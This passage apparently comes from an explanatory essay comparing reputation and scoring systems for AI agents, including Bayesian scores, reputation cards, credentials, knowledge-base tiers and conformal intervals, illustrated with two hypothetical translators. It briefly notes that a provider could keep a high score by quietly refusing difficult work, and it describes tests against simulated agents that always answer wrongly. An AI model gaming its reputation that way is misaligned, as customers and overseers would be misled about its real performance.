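The prior and the confidence formula both pull the newcomer's score towards 0.5. The prior lowers it from a perfect 1.0 to 0.80, and the confidence formula then lowers it to 0.65. The newcomer still fares better than under the 5% lower bound, since the translator with 60 successes in 100 jobs would score 0.60 and rank below the newcomer.

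The rapid forgetting is a bigger problem for a translator. The newcomer would drop out of the recommendations within four days and the veteran after 19 days. A provider that received one full-weight rating a week would never reach a confidence of 0.3, however good its work. A three-day half-life suits a web service that thousands of agents call every day and may break overnight, but a market for occasional jobs would need a much longer one.

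Cairn also stores the reasons that raters give and lets agents search them by meaning. If the veteran usually failed at rush jobs, a chooser with an urgent document could find those complaints. In a test with 894 task descriptions and 218 tools and data sources, the one that the agent had used came first in the search results 36% of the time and in the top five 65% of the time. For entities with mostly negative ratings, the top-five figure was only 34%, because descriptions of failures resemble a new task less closely than descriptions of successes. Chard and colleagues therefore warn against treating an entity's absence from the results as evidence that it is safe.

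Cairn was also tested on simulated agents that always gave wrong answers, under three ways of choosing partners. Its success at identifying them was measured by F1, which is 1 when the system finds every such agent and flags no others. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because this filter kept the bad agents from getting the jobs that would have exposed them. The low F1 isn't necessarily bad for customers, who avoid the bad agents anyway, but the filter also excludes every agent without ratings, good or bad, because unrated agents have a confidence of zero.

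A cautious headline number can also hide differences between agents. In a field study, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The average ratings separated the agents clearly, with 73% of them above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35. But three ratings with a weight of 0.5 can move Cairn's score by at most 0.07, so all 5,000 agents would score between 0.43 and 0.57. This narrow range correctly reflects how little evidence three comments provide, but a reader who saw only the scores would miss most of the difference between the agents.

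### Cards and credentials

*AgentReputation* proposes a separate reputation card for each type of work. Each card records the success rate, how recent the evidence is and how strong the checks were. A policy engine then uses the card to choose agents, limit their access or demand a larger deposit from agents with weak evidence.

In the framework's security audit example, one agent has an 85% success rate over 30 expert-reviewed audits. The other has only ten scanner-checked audits, and the proposal doesn't give their success rate. If all ten passed, the second agent would have a higher posterior mean than the first (0.92 against 0.83) and even a higher 5% lower bound (0.76 against 0.71). If each scanner check counted as a quarter of an expert review, the second agent's mean would fall to 0.78 and its lower bound to 0.42. The proposal ranks the types of check from weak to strong but doesn't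 specify how many scanner checks equal one expert review, and the choice of agent can depend on that number.

It also leaves open how newcomers should start. It suggests higher deposits, low-stakes trial tasks or demonstrations, but says researchers still need to find the right balance. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, another untested proposal, describes a portfolio of signed credentials as an alternative to a single score. Other agents or organisations would issue these credentials for specific skills, such as translating legal documents. A customer would search for providers with the right credential from an issuer it trusts.

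A credential could help the newcomer, which might pass an examination long before it had completed 98 jobs. But the customer would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer. The credential would be more useful if the issuer also published how many holders later did their jobs well.

### Tiers in a shared knowledge base

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses tiers to decide which agents may approve entries in a shared knowledge base. New agents have the lowest voting weight and may not review other agents' work until they reach a minimum number of interactions. Established agents need that number and a minimum posterior mean, and trusted agents need a higher mean.

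As written, the trusted tier has no minimum number of interactions, so the newcomer could qualify with 0.80 after three jobs. Johnson presumably intends agents to pass through the tiers in order.

An agent can also keep its tier after the evidence for it has decayed. In this protocol, both parameters of the Beta distribution shrink by the same proportion while an agent is inactive. At the rate in Johnson's simulation, 300 idle rounds would turn the veteran's Beta(80, 20) into Beta(4, 1), the same distribution as the newcomer's. The veteran would keep its tier because its mean would still be 0.80 and its lifetime count would still be 98 interactions. An operator could prevent this by basing the tier on the remaining evidence instead of the lifetime count.

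Johnson tested a simplified version of the protocol with 100 simulated agents. In the harder of two scenarios, where only a quarter of the agents were honest, 80.7% of the entries the protocol accepted were good, compared with 74.0% under a simple majority vote. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 6.9 percentage points in that scenario, while keeping votes secret until everyone had voted accounted for 8.2 to 8.6 points across the two scenarios. The population was closed, so the results don't show how the tiers would affect agents that join later.

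### A published mean in a simulated labour market

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulate a platform where AI agents bid for work. The platform stores discounted evidence counts for each agent and type of job, and publishes the posterior mean. It then chooses among bids with a formula that, before random variation, is proportional to

$$(\text{reputation})^{0.6} \times \left( \frac{\text{price}}{\text{budget}} \right)^{-0.4} .$$

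In one experiment, each new outcome reduced the weight of earlier ones by 15%, and the prior counted as a single job. With these settings and a base rate of 0.5, the veteran would have a published reputation of 0.77 if its failures were spread evenly through its record, and the newcomer would have 0.86. The veteran would have to bid about 16% less than the newcomer to have an equal chance of being chosen. A newcomer with a good start therefore does very well on this platform, whereas it would get no work under a 5% lower bound. Agents can also raise their reputation through a benchmark test after training, so they don't depend entirely on being chosen.

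Chiu and colleagues found that a few agents could take most of the work when each could do many jobs at once. On a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one agent gets everything, inequality was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. This fits the argument for separate reputation cards, since each agent could build a record in its own niche. But the variety of jobs and the number of records increased together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separate records contributed.

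### Intervals that leave some pairs unranked

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) presents AgentPulse, a system that publishes an interval around each agent's score. The score combines benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and signs of active development. To make an interval, the system forecasts the score, finds the margin that 80% of its past forecasting errors fell within, and extends the interval by that margin on either side of the forecast. This conformal method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, but not that they follow a bell curve.

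For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the intervals contained the later score 81% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for the 15 most volatile agents. When Gao and colleagues calibrated volatile and stable agents separately, the 65% figure rose to 80%, but the intervals for the volatile group became 22% wider.

AgentPulse also does not rank two agents against each other when the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among 50 agents, it left 31% unranked, or 50% after correcting for the number of comparisons. A leaderboard that listed all 50 agents in order would hide this uncertainty.

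But the intervals describe where an agent's composite score will be in a day or so, not how often the agent succeeds. An agent could have a very stable score because its popularity and benchmark results rarely change, while customers know almost nothing about how well it does their kind of work. The same ranking rule would leave the two translators unranked, because either could easily have the higher success rate. That would be accurate, but a customer who needs a translation still has to hire one of them.

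### Whether stored counts make up for a misleading headline

One objection to all these compromises is that users will look only at the single score. The experiments with human shoppers support this objection, because the shoppers often overlooked the number of ratings. The usual reply is that the counts remain available for audit.

This reply is convincing when somebody disputes a score. Cairn never deletes a rating event, and replaying its log reproduces every score exactly, so an auditor can check the operator's arithmetic and designers can try a new formula on the old ratings before adopting it. Stored counts also help programs that request them, because software can read two numbers as easily as one, but they don't help a program that reads only the average.

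The reply fails when the headline number determines which evidence the system collects. If customers avoid the newcomer because its lower bound is low, an auditor can recalculate its mean or interval but cannot tell how the newcomer would have done on the jobs it never got. The auditor also cannot tell whether a provider kept a high score by refusing difficult work, unless the log includes refusals.

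Automatic rules can also act on the headline number long before any audit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests cancelling an agent's permissions if its reputation score drops suddenly. If the rule reacted to a fall of 0.10 in the posterior mean, the newcomer would lose its permissions after one failure, while the veteran would keep them until its 15th failure in a row. A rule that used the counts could distinguish bad luck from a real change, but the designer would have to build that in from the start.

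A system that stores the counts could tailor the number it returns to each customer's stated needs. It could give the posterior mean to a customer with one small job, a lower bound to one with a large contract and doubts about the prior, and a score with a bonus for uncertainty to one with a hundred documents. Each customer would still see a single number, but those who can tolerate some poor results would give newcomers a chance to build a record.
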